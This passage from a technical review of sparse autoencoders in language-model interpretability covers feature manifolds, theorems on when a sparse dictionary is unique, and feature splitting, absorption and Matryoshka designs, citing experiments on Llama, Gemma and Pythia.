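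The theorem's conditions are demanding. It assumes that the dictionary already contains the right k atoms, so it does not show that training will find them. One pair of near-duplicate atoms anywhere in the dictionary breaks the incoherence condition. The proof also replaces the SAE's encoder with a slower algorithm that picks atoms one at a time, so it does not address the amortisation gap.

The proof also allows negative strengths, which ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK codes do not. With the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), a non-negative code reconstructs only a quarter of the unit circle exactly. Its best reconstruction of the point (−1, 0) is zero, and over the whole circle it loses half the variance. Covering the circle takes at least three atoms in its plane. Among any three directions in a plane, two must lie along lines no more than 60 degrees apart, so μ is at least ½, above the theorem's limit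 of ⅓. The theorem therefore can't apply to a non-negative SAE that accurately reconstructs a circle centred on the origin.

A circle away from the origin is easier to capture. Suppose it lies at a height h above the origin in a third dimension, so that capture can use three atoms. If h is at least √2 times the radius, the cone of three perpendicular atoms can contain the whole circle, so non-negative strengths are enough. The cone-like shapes in GPT-2 have this kind of offset, though it may not be large enough.

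### What trained SAEs learn

To see which of these outcomes training produces, Bhalla's team built a benchmark of 48 manifolds, with six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. Each manifold has its own randomly oriented subspace in 128 dimensions. Each data point is the sum of one point from each of four manifolds. The team trained TopK SAEs on this data with 512 latents and between 3 and 25 active at once. To measure capture, they selected as many atoms as a manifold has dimensions and checked how much of its variance those atoms reconstructed.

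The SAEs shattered the manifolds when very few latents were active and diluted them when many were. They captured the manifolds best with about four active latents. That is fewer than expected from the theory, because four manifolds from this collection span ten or eleven dimensions on average, and capturing all four would take at least that many latents. A statistical method for grouping atoms worked best with about 8 to 16 active latents, which is closer to the expected number.

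On Llama-3.1-8B, the team compared five designs: ReLU with a sum penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 atoms. Averaged across designs and manifolds, the explained variance kept rising as the team included more atoms and levelled off only when the number of atoms was well above the manifold's dimension, a pattern they classify as dilution.

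Some of the apparent dilution may come from how the test selects atoms. A compact, exact code for a circle could use four atoms, pointing right, left, up and down. The test picks atoms one at a time, each time choosing the atom whose line captures the most remaining variance. Once it has picked "right", no horizontal variance remains, so "left" would capture nothing more and is not picked next. The first two atoms picked would explain only half the variance, even though the SAE represents the circle perfectly with four.

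Bhalla's team got a more direct picture by drawing tuning curves for latents. Neuroscientists use these plots to show how strongly a cell responds to each value of a stimulus. On the weekday circle, different latents respond to different days, which would be the right result if the model represents the days as seven separate states. On the helix of calendar years, most SAEs had latents for the final digit, active once every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. These latents divide the helix by digit and decade rather than into consecutive stretches, and the digit and the decade may be separate concepts. Several latents on one manifold therefore do not always indicate fragmentation.

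The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a tidier case of tiling. Gurnee and colleagues used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once, and found ten latents that respond to successive ranges of the count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from 45 to 65. For most counts, two latents are active, as in the circle example. Together the ten reproduce the whole curve closely, with slight kinks near the atoms. The dictionary and the curve are both usable descriptions of the count. Gurnee's team prefer the curve for explaining how the model compares the count with the line width, because the dictionary splits that comparison into many small interactions between latents. But they needed the latents to find the curve, and it was easy to plot only because they already knew which quantity to plot.

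### Grouping atoms by how their latents interact

When nobody knows the concept in advance, researchers have to work out which atoms belong to the same manifold. Engels's team used the cosine similarity of the atoms, but this can miss atoms on opposite sides of a circle, or perpendicular atoms that jointly capture a manifold. Bhalla and colleagues instead use the pattern of activity across latents. They write sᵢ = 1 when latent i is active and −1 when it is not, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It makes the probability of a pattern s proportional to

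exp(the sum of Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over all pairs + the sum of hᵢsᵢ over all latents).

The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. Given the states of all other latents, the coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Within a group, capture should produce mostly positive couplings, shattering should produce mostly negative ones, and dilution should produce a mixture. The method therefore groups latents by the size of their couplings, regardless of sign. It then checks whether each group's codes vary in only a few dimensions, as they should on a manifold.

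In a small test with three latents each for colours, days and temperatures, the couplings separated the three groups clearly. So did a simpler measure of how often one latent is active when another is, but cosine similarity between atoms did not. On a BatchTopK SAE for Llama, the full method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a manifold the team had not looked for, which orders scientific passages by how uncertain or imprecise a measurement is.

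Bhalla and colleagues still call such grouping unreliable, and a workaround until someone designs an SAE to find manifolds directly. A latent that responds to several unrelated concepts blurs the couplings, and dilution, which they consider typical of current SAEs, leaves no clear groups. The rule that a zero coupling means independence also assumes that every pattern of activity is possible, but a TopK encoder fixes the number of active latents. Nor does a strong coupling show that two latents belong to one concept, since latents for "Christmas" and "December" could be strongly coupled because they often occur together.

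### When latents pile up on common manifolds

Tiling also has a cost, because each latent that covers a stretch of a common manifold is unavailable for a rarer concept. Michaud and colleagues treat this as a budgeting problem. An SAE has N latents and gives nᵢ of them to concept i, which is present in a fraction pᵢ of activations. If the concepts occupy perpendicular subspaces and no latent serves two of them, the average loss is the sum of pᵢL(nᵢ), where L(n) is the loss on a concept that has n latents. The researchers rank concepts from most to least common and assume that

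pᵢ is proportional to i^(−1−α), and L(n) is proportional to n^(−β).

A large α means that frequency falls steeply from common concepts to rare ones. A small β means that the loss on each manifold falls slowly as latents are added, so additional latents remain useful even when the manifold already has many.

At the best allocation, one more latent would reduce the total loss by the same amount wherever it went. That reduction is proportional to pᵢnᵢ^(−1−β), so nᵢ must be proportional to i^(−γ), with γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β). There are two cases:

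- If α < β, γ is below 1, and the number of concepts with at least one latent grows in proportion to N.
- If β < α, γ is above 1. The most common manifolds then keep a fixed share of all latents, however large the SAE becomes, and the number of concepts found grows only as N^(1/γ).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, an SAE ten times as large would find only about five times as many concepts. In a simulation where only the most common concept was a manifold and every other concept needed one latent, an SAE with 100 million latents found just three million concepts.

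Nobody knows which case applies to real networks. Michaud's team measured a β of about 0.05 when they trained SAEs on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. They estimated α at 0.5 to 0.7 from the frequencies of latents in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. However, the slopes of frequency against rank on a logarithmic plot were −0.57 and −0.74, and the slope in their formula is −(1 + α), which would make α negative. They warn that tiling itself would distort the frequencies.

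Michaud's team found their strongest evidence against a pile-up in manifolds whose points vary in distance from the origin, as they do when a concept can be more or less intense. When the distances ranged from 0.5 to 2, ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs stopped improving at about 2d latents, where d is the number of dimensions. The team think these SAEs use two latents per axis, one for each direction, because a latent's activation can't be negative.

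The encoder's bias probably explains why these SAEs do not tile. To be active only within 45 degrees of its atom on a circle of radius 1, a ReLU latent needs a threshold of about 0.71. With that threshold, it is active within 69 degrees at radius 2 and never active at radius 0.5. A latent with no threshold covers the same half-plane at every radius. This reasoning does not extend to TopK, which can select latents by angle alone, and Michaud's team did not test it. The team is also unsure what happens when a curve twists through many dimensions. The ten character-count latents in Haiku respond to separate stretches of their curve, but they are not evidence of a pile-up, because ten is below 2d, which is 12 for a curve in six dimensions.

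Heavy tiling should also leave many atoms almost parallel. Atoms in Gemma Scope were more similar to their nearest neighbours than random directions would be, but in some of the SAEs only 10 to 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the SAE that Michaud's team examined more closely, these neighbours were never active, so they were not tiling anything. This is evidence against only very fine tiling, because atoms evenly spaced around a circle are that similar to their neighbours only if there are at least 26 of them.

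### Probing for a manifold directly

Researchers who already have labels for a concept can look for its manifold without a dictionary. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, introduces the Manifold Probe for this purpose. An ordinary linear probe predicts one fixed quantity from an activation, such as the year. The Manifold Probe also chooses what to predict:

1. It finds the smooth function of the concept's value that a linear function of the activation predicts best, then the next best that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.
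2. It uses linear regression to find the direction in activation space that goes with each function. Together, the functions and directions trace out the manifold.

Modell applied it to Llama 2-7b, using the titles of 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020 and the names of 17,381 places in the United States. For release dates, the most predictable function was close to the year, but the activations also linearly encoded several other functions of it. Adding vectors from the fitted curve to the activations shifted the release years the model gave.

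As on the circle, rotating the functions and their directions together leaves the manifold unchanged, so the manifold alone does not determine the functions. Modell used a standard method to choose a rotation in which each function is close to zero for most values. The time functions then roughly separated the decades, and many of the space functions picked out individual states. These functions are easy to interpret, but they reflect a preference for sparsity as well as the manifold, much like an SAE's atoms.

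The probe might need tens of thousands of labelled examples for the largest models, unless researchers first reduce the number of dimensions. It also assumes that the concept's value is independent of everything else the activation represents. Song release dates may violate this assumption because songs from the 1950s and 2010s also differ in style and subject, and part of the fitted curve could reflect those differences.

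## When a sparse dictionary is unique

A circle has no preferred set of atoms, because rotating the atoms leaves the reconstruction unchanged. For other data, uniqueness theorems give conditions under which only one dictionary can produce a given set of activations with sparse codes.

These theorems all assume that a dictionary A with M atoms produced the activations, with at most K atoms active in each. They show that if another dictionary B with M atoms reproduces the same activations exactly, also with at most K atoms active in each, then B's atoms are A's atoms, possibly reordered and rescaled. Because the theorems assume that A exists, they don't apply to a network that does not build its activations as sparse sums.

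### The classical conditions

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that a sparse dictionary is unique under three conditions. Each code must use at most K atoms, any 2K atoms must be linearly independent, and the data must cover the combinations of atoms at varied strengths.

The number 2K comes from subtracting one code from another. If two different codes with K active atoms gave the same activation, their difference would be a combination of at most 2K atoms that sums to zero, which is impossible if every 2K atoms are linearly independent. The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of atoms, so the condition is that the spark exceeds 2K. The atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) have a spark of 3, so codes with one active atom are unique but codes with two are not. This is why (3,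 2) had two different codes earlier.

This makes the codes unique when A is known, but determining A itself requires varied data. If each activation uses only one atom, M activations are enough, one for each atom. Each activation must also be a multiple of some atom in B. No two activations can be multiples of the same atom in B, because then two of A's atoms would be parallel. B's atoms therefore correspond one-to-one with A's.

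For larger K, the proof works with subspaces:

1. Activations that use the same K atoms of A fill a K-dimensional subspace.
2. If the data contain enough of these activations, at least K of them must also share a combination of K atoms in B. Those atoms then span the same subspace.
3. Two subspaces whose combinations share one atom intersect in that atom's line. For K = 2, the plane of atoms 1 and 2 meets the plane of atoms 1 and 3 along atom 1, so B must have an atom on that line.

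Hillar and Sommer show that K + 1 random activations for each combination of K active atoms are enough for uniqueness. With 100 atoms and three active, there are 161,700 combinations, so this takes 646,800 activations. With 4,096 atoms and 40 active, which is small for an SAE, it takes about 10⁹⁸. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and computer experiments suggest that far less data is enough in practice.

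### Which combinations have to occur

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) show in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that a dictionary can be unique even if most combinations of its atoms never occur in the data. Their theorem requires that every atom appear in the same number of combinations, and that the combinations containing a given atom have only that atom in common. Only the atoms in any two combinations that occur then need to be linearly independent together.

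The six atoms for three colours and three shapes meet these conditions. Every object has one colour and one shape, so only nine of the fifteen possible pairs of atoms occur. The three pairs that include "blue" have only that atom in common, and any two pairs involve at most four atoms. If those atoms are independent, 16 activations for each of the nine pairs, 144 in all, determine the dictionary.

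The 16 activations must combine colour and shape in different proportions. If every strength is 1, the nine-atom dictionary of combinations fits just as well. When the colour and shape strengths vary separately, the activations for blue squares spread over a two-dimensional region, so one "blue square" atom cannot reproduce them.

Garfinkle and Hillar also allow for noise. If the noise is small enough, the error in the recovered atoms is at most proportional to it. The theorem also applies when the guessed dictionary size is wrong. For example, if there are 100 true atoms, each in three combinations, and the learned dictionary has 110, it must still contain at least 80 of the true ones.

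Checking the spark of a large dictionary is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. In 2025, *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* reported a possible way to avoid this check. If a TopK SAE has exactly k active latents and no reconstruction error, encoding and decoding return every sparse code unchanged, which implies a spark above 2k. But standard SAEs with overcomplete dictionaries cannot return every sparse code unchanged when k is at least 2, by the rank argument of O'Neill and colleagues.

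### The atomic theory

The classical theorems compare dictionaries of a known size and sparsity. Nobody knows either number for a language model, so Peng and colleagues ask what happens when both can vary. They postulate a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every activation is exactly a non-negative combination of at most K of the M unit-length atoms in the dictionary A. They call these atoms the atomic features.

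The postulate also includes the lower restricted isometry property. For some fixed γ between 0 and 1,

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2K non-zero entries.

This property means that no combination of up to 2K atoms comes close to cancelling out, whereas linear independence rules out only exact cancellation. So if two sparse codes are far apart, their activations are too. With γ = ½, for example, any two atoms must be at least 41 degrees apart. Random directions satisfy the property with high probability given enough dimensions, and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of M.

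The uniqueness theorem also requires the codes to be rich. For every group of K atoms, there must be inputs that activate exactly those atoms, in proportions varied enough that the codes do not fit into finitely many lower-dimensional subspaces. For K = 2, the pairs of strengths cannot all lie on finitely many lines through the origin. No finite set of inputs meets this condition, and a model with a finite vocabulary and context window has only finitely many inputs, so the condition is strictly an idealisation.

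The requirement that every combination of features occur is a bigger problem. If "music" is active whenever "jazz" is, combinations that include "jazz" but not "music" never occur. Peng and colleagues treat such hierarchies in a separate theorem.

Theorem 1 concerns a rival dictionary with m atoms and at most k active, which must have its own lower restricted isometry property. They call the rival efficient if any one of these holds:

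- It has the same size and sparsity as A (m = M and k = K).
- It uses fewer active atoms (k < K).
- It has fewer atoms and uses less than twice as many at once (m < M and k < 2K).

If the codes are rich, every efficient dictionary that reproduces all the activations is identical to A, up to the order of the atoms. Suppose there are 100,000 atomic features, with at most 50 active on any input. Every exact dictionary must then use at least 50 atoms on some input, and one with 99,999 atoms must use at least 100.

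Because of richness, and because B has only finitely many combinations of k atoms, any K atoms in A must lie in the span of one such combination. Those K atoms span a K-dimensional subspace, so k must be at least K. If the two dictionaries have the same size and sparsity, intersecting subspaces recovers the atoms one by one, as in the classical proof.

The remaining case, where B is smaller than A, requires a different argument. Each atom of A is a sum of some atoms of B, so we can link it to those atoms. By Hall's marriage theorem, every atom of A can have its own partner among its links if every group of A's atoms is linked to at least as many atoms of B. Independence guarantees this for groups of up to 2K atoms. If k is less than 2K, any group of up to K atoms is also linked to fewer than 2K atoms of B. Peng and colleagues prove that these two facts imply Hall's condition for groups of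 every size. B must then have at least M atoms, so it can be smaller than A only if k is at least 2K.

For almost every choice of atoms, shrinking the dictionary costs much more than this. A related theorem in the same paper shows that a dictionary with m atoms needs at least

k ≥ 1 + (d − 1)(M − m)/M

active atoms on some input, where d is the number of dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, removing a tenth of the atoms would require at least 411.

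Theorem 1 does not exclude larger dictionaries, since adding an atom that is never active leaves every reconstruction unchanged. But the intersection argument still applies to a larger dictionary with k = K, so it must contain every atom of A.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a reader could take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. If researchers found two different dictionaries that were both exact and efficient, at least one premise would have to be false. Disagreement between trained SAEs is weaker evidence, because their reconstructions are not exact.

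### Dictionaries that are too small

An SAE probably has fewer latents than a large model has concepts. Theorem 2, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, concerns a learned dictionary with m < M atoms. It assumes that the dictionary has the correct sparsity K, satisfies the lower restricted isometry property, and achieves a reconstruction error within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

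The data have to be regular. Exactly K atoms are active on each input, their strengths spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, and no atom always accompanies another. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the m most common. The theorem guarantees that the learned dictionary contains a close match for atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C·T(m),

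where C does not depend on m or M. The match covers both the atom's direction and the inputs on which it is active.

A dictionary that kept the m most common atoms would have an error of at most K·T(m), so the learned dictionary's error can't be much larger. If an atom is far more common than this error allows for, the learned dictionary must accurately reconstruct most combinations that include it. The hard step is to show that for each such combination, a single group of K learned atoms spans nearly the same subspace. The lower restricted isometry property rules out the alternative, in which many groups each cover a small patch of the subspace, because it forces nearby activations to have similar codes. Intersecting the matched subspaces then recovers individual atoms.

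Suppose the prevalences follow a power law, with pᵢ proportional to i^(−α) for atoms ranked from most to least common, and α above 1. The number of atoms the theorem guarantees will be recovered then grows in proportion to m^(1 − 1/α). When α = 2, it grows as the square root of m, so a dictionary a hundred times larger is guaranteed to recover ten times as many atoms.

The guarantee is also weak because the constant constructed in the proof exceeds 10²³, even for K = 2 and γ = ½. The theorem is therefore useful for predicting a trend, but not the number of atoms a particular SAE recovers. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger proportion of atoms than the theorem guarantees, and they think a stronger theorem is possible.

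The guarantee also depends on the exponent α, and both slopes that Michaud and colleagues measured for Gemma Scope latents would put it below 1. If a million atoms followed the steeper slope, with α = 0.74, the most common atom would account for about 0.7% of all activity, and the less common half for about 17%. The theorem would then guarantee no matches for a dictionary of half a million atoms. Latents may differ in frequency from the underlying atoms, so this calculation doesn't show that the theorem fails for Gemma. But it does show that a power law with α above 1 is an assumption that needs evidence. Peng and colleagues test the principle's predictions by comparing SAEs of different sizes.

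### Planes with more atoms than dimensions

The atomic theory and the picture of tiled manifolds make incompatible assumptions about the same atoms. If K is at least 2, any four atoms of A must be independent. Any three vectors in a plane are dependent, so a plane can contain at most two atoms. More generally, an n-dimensional subspace can contain at most n atoms if n is less than 2K. This follows from the definitions and is not a finding about any network.

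The curve of the ten character-count latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku spans about six dimensions. If the latents' atoms lay exactly in those dimensions, they would violate the condition for any K of at least 4. If the atoms pointed slightly out of those dimensions, they could still be independent, but γ would be close to zero, and small errors in the activations could cause large errors in the codes.

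What the data can determine about a plane depends on how the dictionary represents it:

- **Capture.** Two atoms are active at every point. They are independent, but no input activates one without the other. Many other pairs of atoms in the plane fit equally well, so the data determine the plane but not the atoms.
- **Tiling with active neighbours.** Atoms 1 and 2 are active in one region, and atoms 2 and 3 in the next. These two combinations involve three atoms in one plane, so even Garfinkle and Hillar's weaker condition fails.
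- **One atom at a time.** Any two inputs involve at most two atoms from the plane, so the weaker condition can hold.

The weekdays could be an example of the last case, if the model treats them as seven separate states. Suppose each input combines one of seven weekday atoms, which all lie in a plane, with one of seven context atoms. Each weekday occurs with two contexts, and each context with two weekdays. If the context atoms are linearly independent of one another and of the plane, the 14 atoms fit into nine dimensions. They then meet Garfinkle and Hillar's conditions, provided that their strengths vary enough across inputs.

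This uniqueness holds only among dictionaries with 14 atoms and two active at a time. If strengths can be negative, a dictionary with two atoms for the plane and seven for the contexts reproduces the same activations. It has only nine atoms but uses three at once, fewer than the four that Theorem 1 would require of a smaller dictionary. The activations do not determine whether to prefer the sparser code or the smaller dictionary.

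Peng and colleagues propose another way to reconcile atoms with manifolds. If the atoms for neighbouring dates tend to be active together, the activations can form a curve even though the atoms are independent. In their embedding models, small sets of latents reproduced manifolds for dates and colours. Counting the dimensions that a group of atoms spans could distinguish the two accounts. Twelve month atoms that tiled a circle would span only two dimensions, whereas twelve independent atoms would span twelve, even if a plot of the first two principal components showed a circle.

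Both arrangements can occur in one model. Theorem 1's assumption covers the whole dictionary, so a single tiled plane violates it. But if the other atoms are perpendicular to that plane, researchers could project the plane out of the activations and apply the theorem to what remains.

### From a unique dictionary to a trained one

Even if only one dictionary is best, gradient descent may not find it. Hillar and Sommer's theorem applies to any method that reconstructs the data with sparse codes, but they leave open when a method will succeed. Theorem 2 likewise assumes that training has reached a low error.

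*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about training itself, beginning with a uniqueness theorem that allows any number of features, including dictionaries that split one feature into several. The features must be nearly perpendicular and occur together very rarely. With n features, the share of one feature's inputs that also contain any other given feature must be far below 1/√n. For 10,000 features this limit is 1%, and features for "Nadal" and "tennis" would surely occur together more often than that. In a simulation with 256 features, the recovery rate fell sharply as co-occurrence approached the limit.

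Their training theorem covers a simplified SAE. Each latent has a fixed negative bias that keeps it active on only a small share p of inputs, and the SAE's output is so small that the latents do not affect one another. The true features are random and about equally common. If there are enough latents, each feature has at least one that starts out noticeably closer to it than to any other feature, and training increases that difference. After a fixed number of steps, every feature has a latent that points almost exactly along it.

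The theorem requires an impractical number of latents. If each input contains s equally strong features, the requirement is roughly n(1/p)ˢ. With 384 features, three of them active, and p = 1%, that is 384 million latents. In the corresponding simulations, Chen and colleagues used at most three latents per feature. These simulations had a benefit that the proof does not capture. The latents interacted, so once one had learned a feature, training pushed the others less strongly to learn it too.

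*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about SAEs that use the same weights for encoding and decoding, with no bias, when the features form opposite pairs or regular polygons. The correct atoms are among the best solutions, but the codes are often wrong. For example, if two concepts have opposite directions and strengths of 1 and 0.8, the SAE returns strengths of 0.2 and 0.

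Better training could not fix that example, because strengths of 1 and 0.8 produce the same activation as 0.2 and 0, and the activation alone is not enough to tell them apart. The dictionary violates the classical independence condition because its spark is 2. Cui and colleagues prove full recovery, with a unique best solution, only in the limit of extremely sparse features, where almost every non-empty input contains a single concept. This is the easy case of one active atom.

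### An attempt to build identifiable SAEs

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid the question of true features and call an SAE identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data produce nearly the same atoms and codes. Runs can agree on the atoms but still produce different codes, which they prove using four atoms in a plane. For example, suppose unit-length atoms point along (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2). The activation (3, 3) is the sum of the first two with strengths of 3, and also of the last two with strengths of about 2.24. Two encoders could therefore share this dictionary and reconstruct (3, 3) equally well using entirely different latents.

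In their positive theorem, Nelson and colleagues replace the restricted isometry property with a version that covers only the atoms active on pairs of observed inputs. If two SAEs meet this condition, have sufficiently varied codes and reconstruct almost perfectly, their atoms and codes must nearly agree. When the researchers checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean, they found that their original assumption about how varied the codes must be was too weak. The corrected version requires the strengths of the k active atoms to vary over a region with positive volume.

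They consider violations of this assumption pathological because k atoms would then represent fewer than k degrees of freedom. But an SAE that captured the character-count curve would use about six atoms to represent one varying quantity, so the theorem does not cover the case that Bhalla and colleagues consider easiest to interpret.

The team made three changes to bring real SAEs closer to these conditions. They first allowed negative strengths by using the AbsTopK rule, then added a penalty for overlap among atoms likely to be active together, and finally replaced the encoder with one that refines its code over five rounds. The table compares pairs of runs with different random seeds. Atom agreement is the average cosine similarity between paired atoms, ignoring signs. Code agreement is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

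| SAE | Atoms, synthetic data | Codes, synthetic data | Atoms, Pythia-160M | Codes, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| AbsTopK | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| AbsTopK with penalty | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| AbsTopK with penalty and five rounds | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On synthetic activations that were exact sparse sums of 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions, the full design was almost perfectly identifiable. On Pythia, it reconstructed the activations best of the four designs, but its runs agreed least with one another. The penalty reduced the overlap between atoms, but agreement between runs fell slightly.

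Nelson and colleagues think that optimisation is the main remaining obstacle, though they also suggest that the dictionaries may be too small. A third possibility is that Pythia's activations are not sparse sums from a single dictionary. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody knows what dictionary the SAEs ought to find.

### Meeting the conditions

Researchers can sometimes confirm uniqueness after training. Garfinkle and Hillar point out that if a learned dictionary and its codes satisfy the theorem's conditions, no different dictionary of the same size can fit the data equally well with equally sparse codes. Researchers could check this without knowing the true features, but they would need enough data for each combination of atoms and a reconstruction error below a threshold that depends on how close the atoms are to being linearly dependent. SAEs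 on language models commonly leave 15% or more of the variance unexplained, and the theorems give no reason to expect that this remainder comes from the same kind of dictionary.

Even a confirmed uniqueness result would hold only within a class of models. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) includes a minimum spark in its definition of one such class, along with sparse codes and a linear decoder. The data may allow only one dictionary within that class, but the theorem cannot rule out a description in terms of curves or regions, because such a description lies outside the class.

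Barez and colleagues expect language models to violate the independence conditions, because correlated concepts probably make some atoms too similar. A possible solution they describe is to fine-tune the language model together with its SAE and push the atoms towards being perpendicular, so that each activation has a unique code. The resulting dictionary describes the fine-tuned model, and the original model may not have used the same features.

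## Whether features survive when the dictionary grows

If a network builds its activations from one fixed list of atoms, a larger SAE should keep the atoms that a smaller one found and add rarer ones, as Peng and colleagues' recovery principle predicts. In practice, latents often change as the dictionary grows. Researchers disagree about whether this is evidence against a fixed list of atoms or only against the way they train SAEs.

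### Splitting, composition and absorption

In feature splitting, a broad latent in a small SAE is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger SAE. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text. A larger SAE had three latents instead, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. Splitting can be harmless, as when a latent for words starting with "L" splits into one for upper case and one for lower case, which together still cover all those words. But an SAE might have latents for commas, full stops and question marks and none for punctuation in general, even if the model uses the general concept. The direction for punctuation is then present only as a component of the directions for the specific marks.

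In composition, an SAE merges independent concepts. With three colours and three shapes, for example, it might learn nine atoms for combinations such as "blue square" instead of six for the individual colours and shapes.

In absorption, a general latent remains in the dictionary but is inactive on some inputs it should cover, because a more specific latent is active instead. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) illustrates this with the word "short". Because the word starts with S, an SAE can add the "starts with S" direction to its atom for "short" and leave the general "starts with S" latent inactive on that word. This gives the same reconstruction with one fewer active latent.

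They reproduced this with four perpendicular features of strength 1 and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature (the child) occurred only together with another (the parent), the parent's latent was active only when the child was absent, and the child's atom pointed along the sum of both directions. The sparsity penalty is lower this way because, when both features are present, separate latents have strengths that sum to 2, while a combined atom of length one needs a strength of only √2 (about 1.41).

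The same thing happens in Gemma-2-2B. In one layer-3 SAE, a latent detected tokens starting with S with an F1 of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. The atom for "short" had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a linear probe for the letter S, about a fifth of the general atom's. But its latent was about five times as strong, so it contributed about as much of the letter's direction as the general latent normally did. Switching off the "short" latent had by far the largest effect of any latent on the model's ability to name the first letter. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from the atom, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect, so the model had been getting the letter from the latent's contribution along that direction.

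Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the general latents are completely inactive and a single other latent dominates. The letter latents missed many words in sparse SAEs, and in dense SAEs they were also active on words that start with other letters, so allowing more active latents did not simply solve the problem.

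### An ambiguity between parent and child

A short identity shows why hierarchies cause trouble. Suppose concept j is a child of concept i, so that i is present whenever j is. Then for any number λ,

zᵢaᵢ + zⱼaⱼ = (zᵢ + λzⱼ)aᵢ + zⱼ(aⱼ − λaᵢ).

The two sides are equal because the terms in λ cancel. The right-hand side replaces the child's atom with aⱼ − λaᵢ, which we can rescale to length one, and adjusts the parent's strength to compensate. It reconstructs every activation equally well and uses at most two latents, as before. Sparsity would favour the original atoms if the child could occur without its parent, because the replacements would need two latents for an input that the originals describe with one, but a strict hierarchy has no such inputs.

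If λ is positive, both latents are active on the same inputs as before, so only their atoms and strengths are ambiguous. If λ is −1, the parent's new strength is zᵢ − zⱼ. When parent and child are always equally strong, this is zero whenever the child is present, which is absorption. But if the child is sometimes stronger than the parent, zᵢ − zⱼ is sometimes negative, which a non-negative code cannot represent. Peng and colleagues assume that both strengths vary over the whole range from 0 to 1, so the child is sometimes far stronger than the parent, which rules out every negative λ.

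Where negative values are possible, an SAE's sum penalty favours them. If aᵢ and aⱼ are perpendicular, the sum of the strengths after rescaling is

zᵢ + (λ + √(1 + λ²))zⱼ.

The factor multiplying zⱼ is 2.41 for λ = 1, 1 for λ = 0 and 0.41 for λ = −1, so the penalty is smallest at the lowest λ that keeps the parent's strength non-negative. TopK doesn't penalise strengths, so absorption helps only when the parent's latent becomes completely inactive and frees a place for another.

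### The geometry of hierarchical concepts

Geometry could resolve the ambiguity if the parent's direction is perpendicular to what the child adds. The inner product of aᵢ with aⱼ − λaᵢ is then −λ, so the two atoms are perpendicular only when λ = 0.

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, by Park and colleagues, gives a reason to expect such an arrangement. According to the summary in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025), the loss used to train language models encourages parent and child concepts to occupy perpendicular subspaces, while concepts at the same level form polytopes. For example, "mammal", "bird" and "fish" could be the corners of a triangle perpendicular to the direction for "animal". Costa and colleagues call a dictionary conditionally orthogonal if atoms from different levels of a hierarchy are always perpendicular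 but atoms on the same level may overlap.

SAE researchers can't assume that this holds throughout a network. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes that the method of Park and colleagues handles only single-token concepts, so it can't treat "Babe Ruth" as a kind of baseball player. Park and colleagues' result also concerns the unembedding layer, which converts the final activation into scores for the next token, whereas SAEs usually describe earlier layers. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces the geometry to how often words occur together. If so, a hierarchical arrangement is weak evidence that the model computes with a separate parent concept.

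### Building a hierarchy into the SAE

Some SAE designs try to prevent absorption. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) train several nested dictionaries at once. The first m₁ latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, as must the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all these dictionaries.

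Suppose a Matryoshka SAE has the parent's latent in its first group and the child's in a later one. If an input contains both concepts at strength 1 in perpendicular directions, the first group's squared error is 1 when the parent's latent is active and 2 when it is inactive. Absorption turns off the parent's latent, so it increases the loss. On synthetic data with a tree of features, the parents' latents in a standard SAE were inactive whenever a child was present, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered parents and children correctly.

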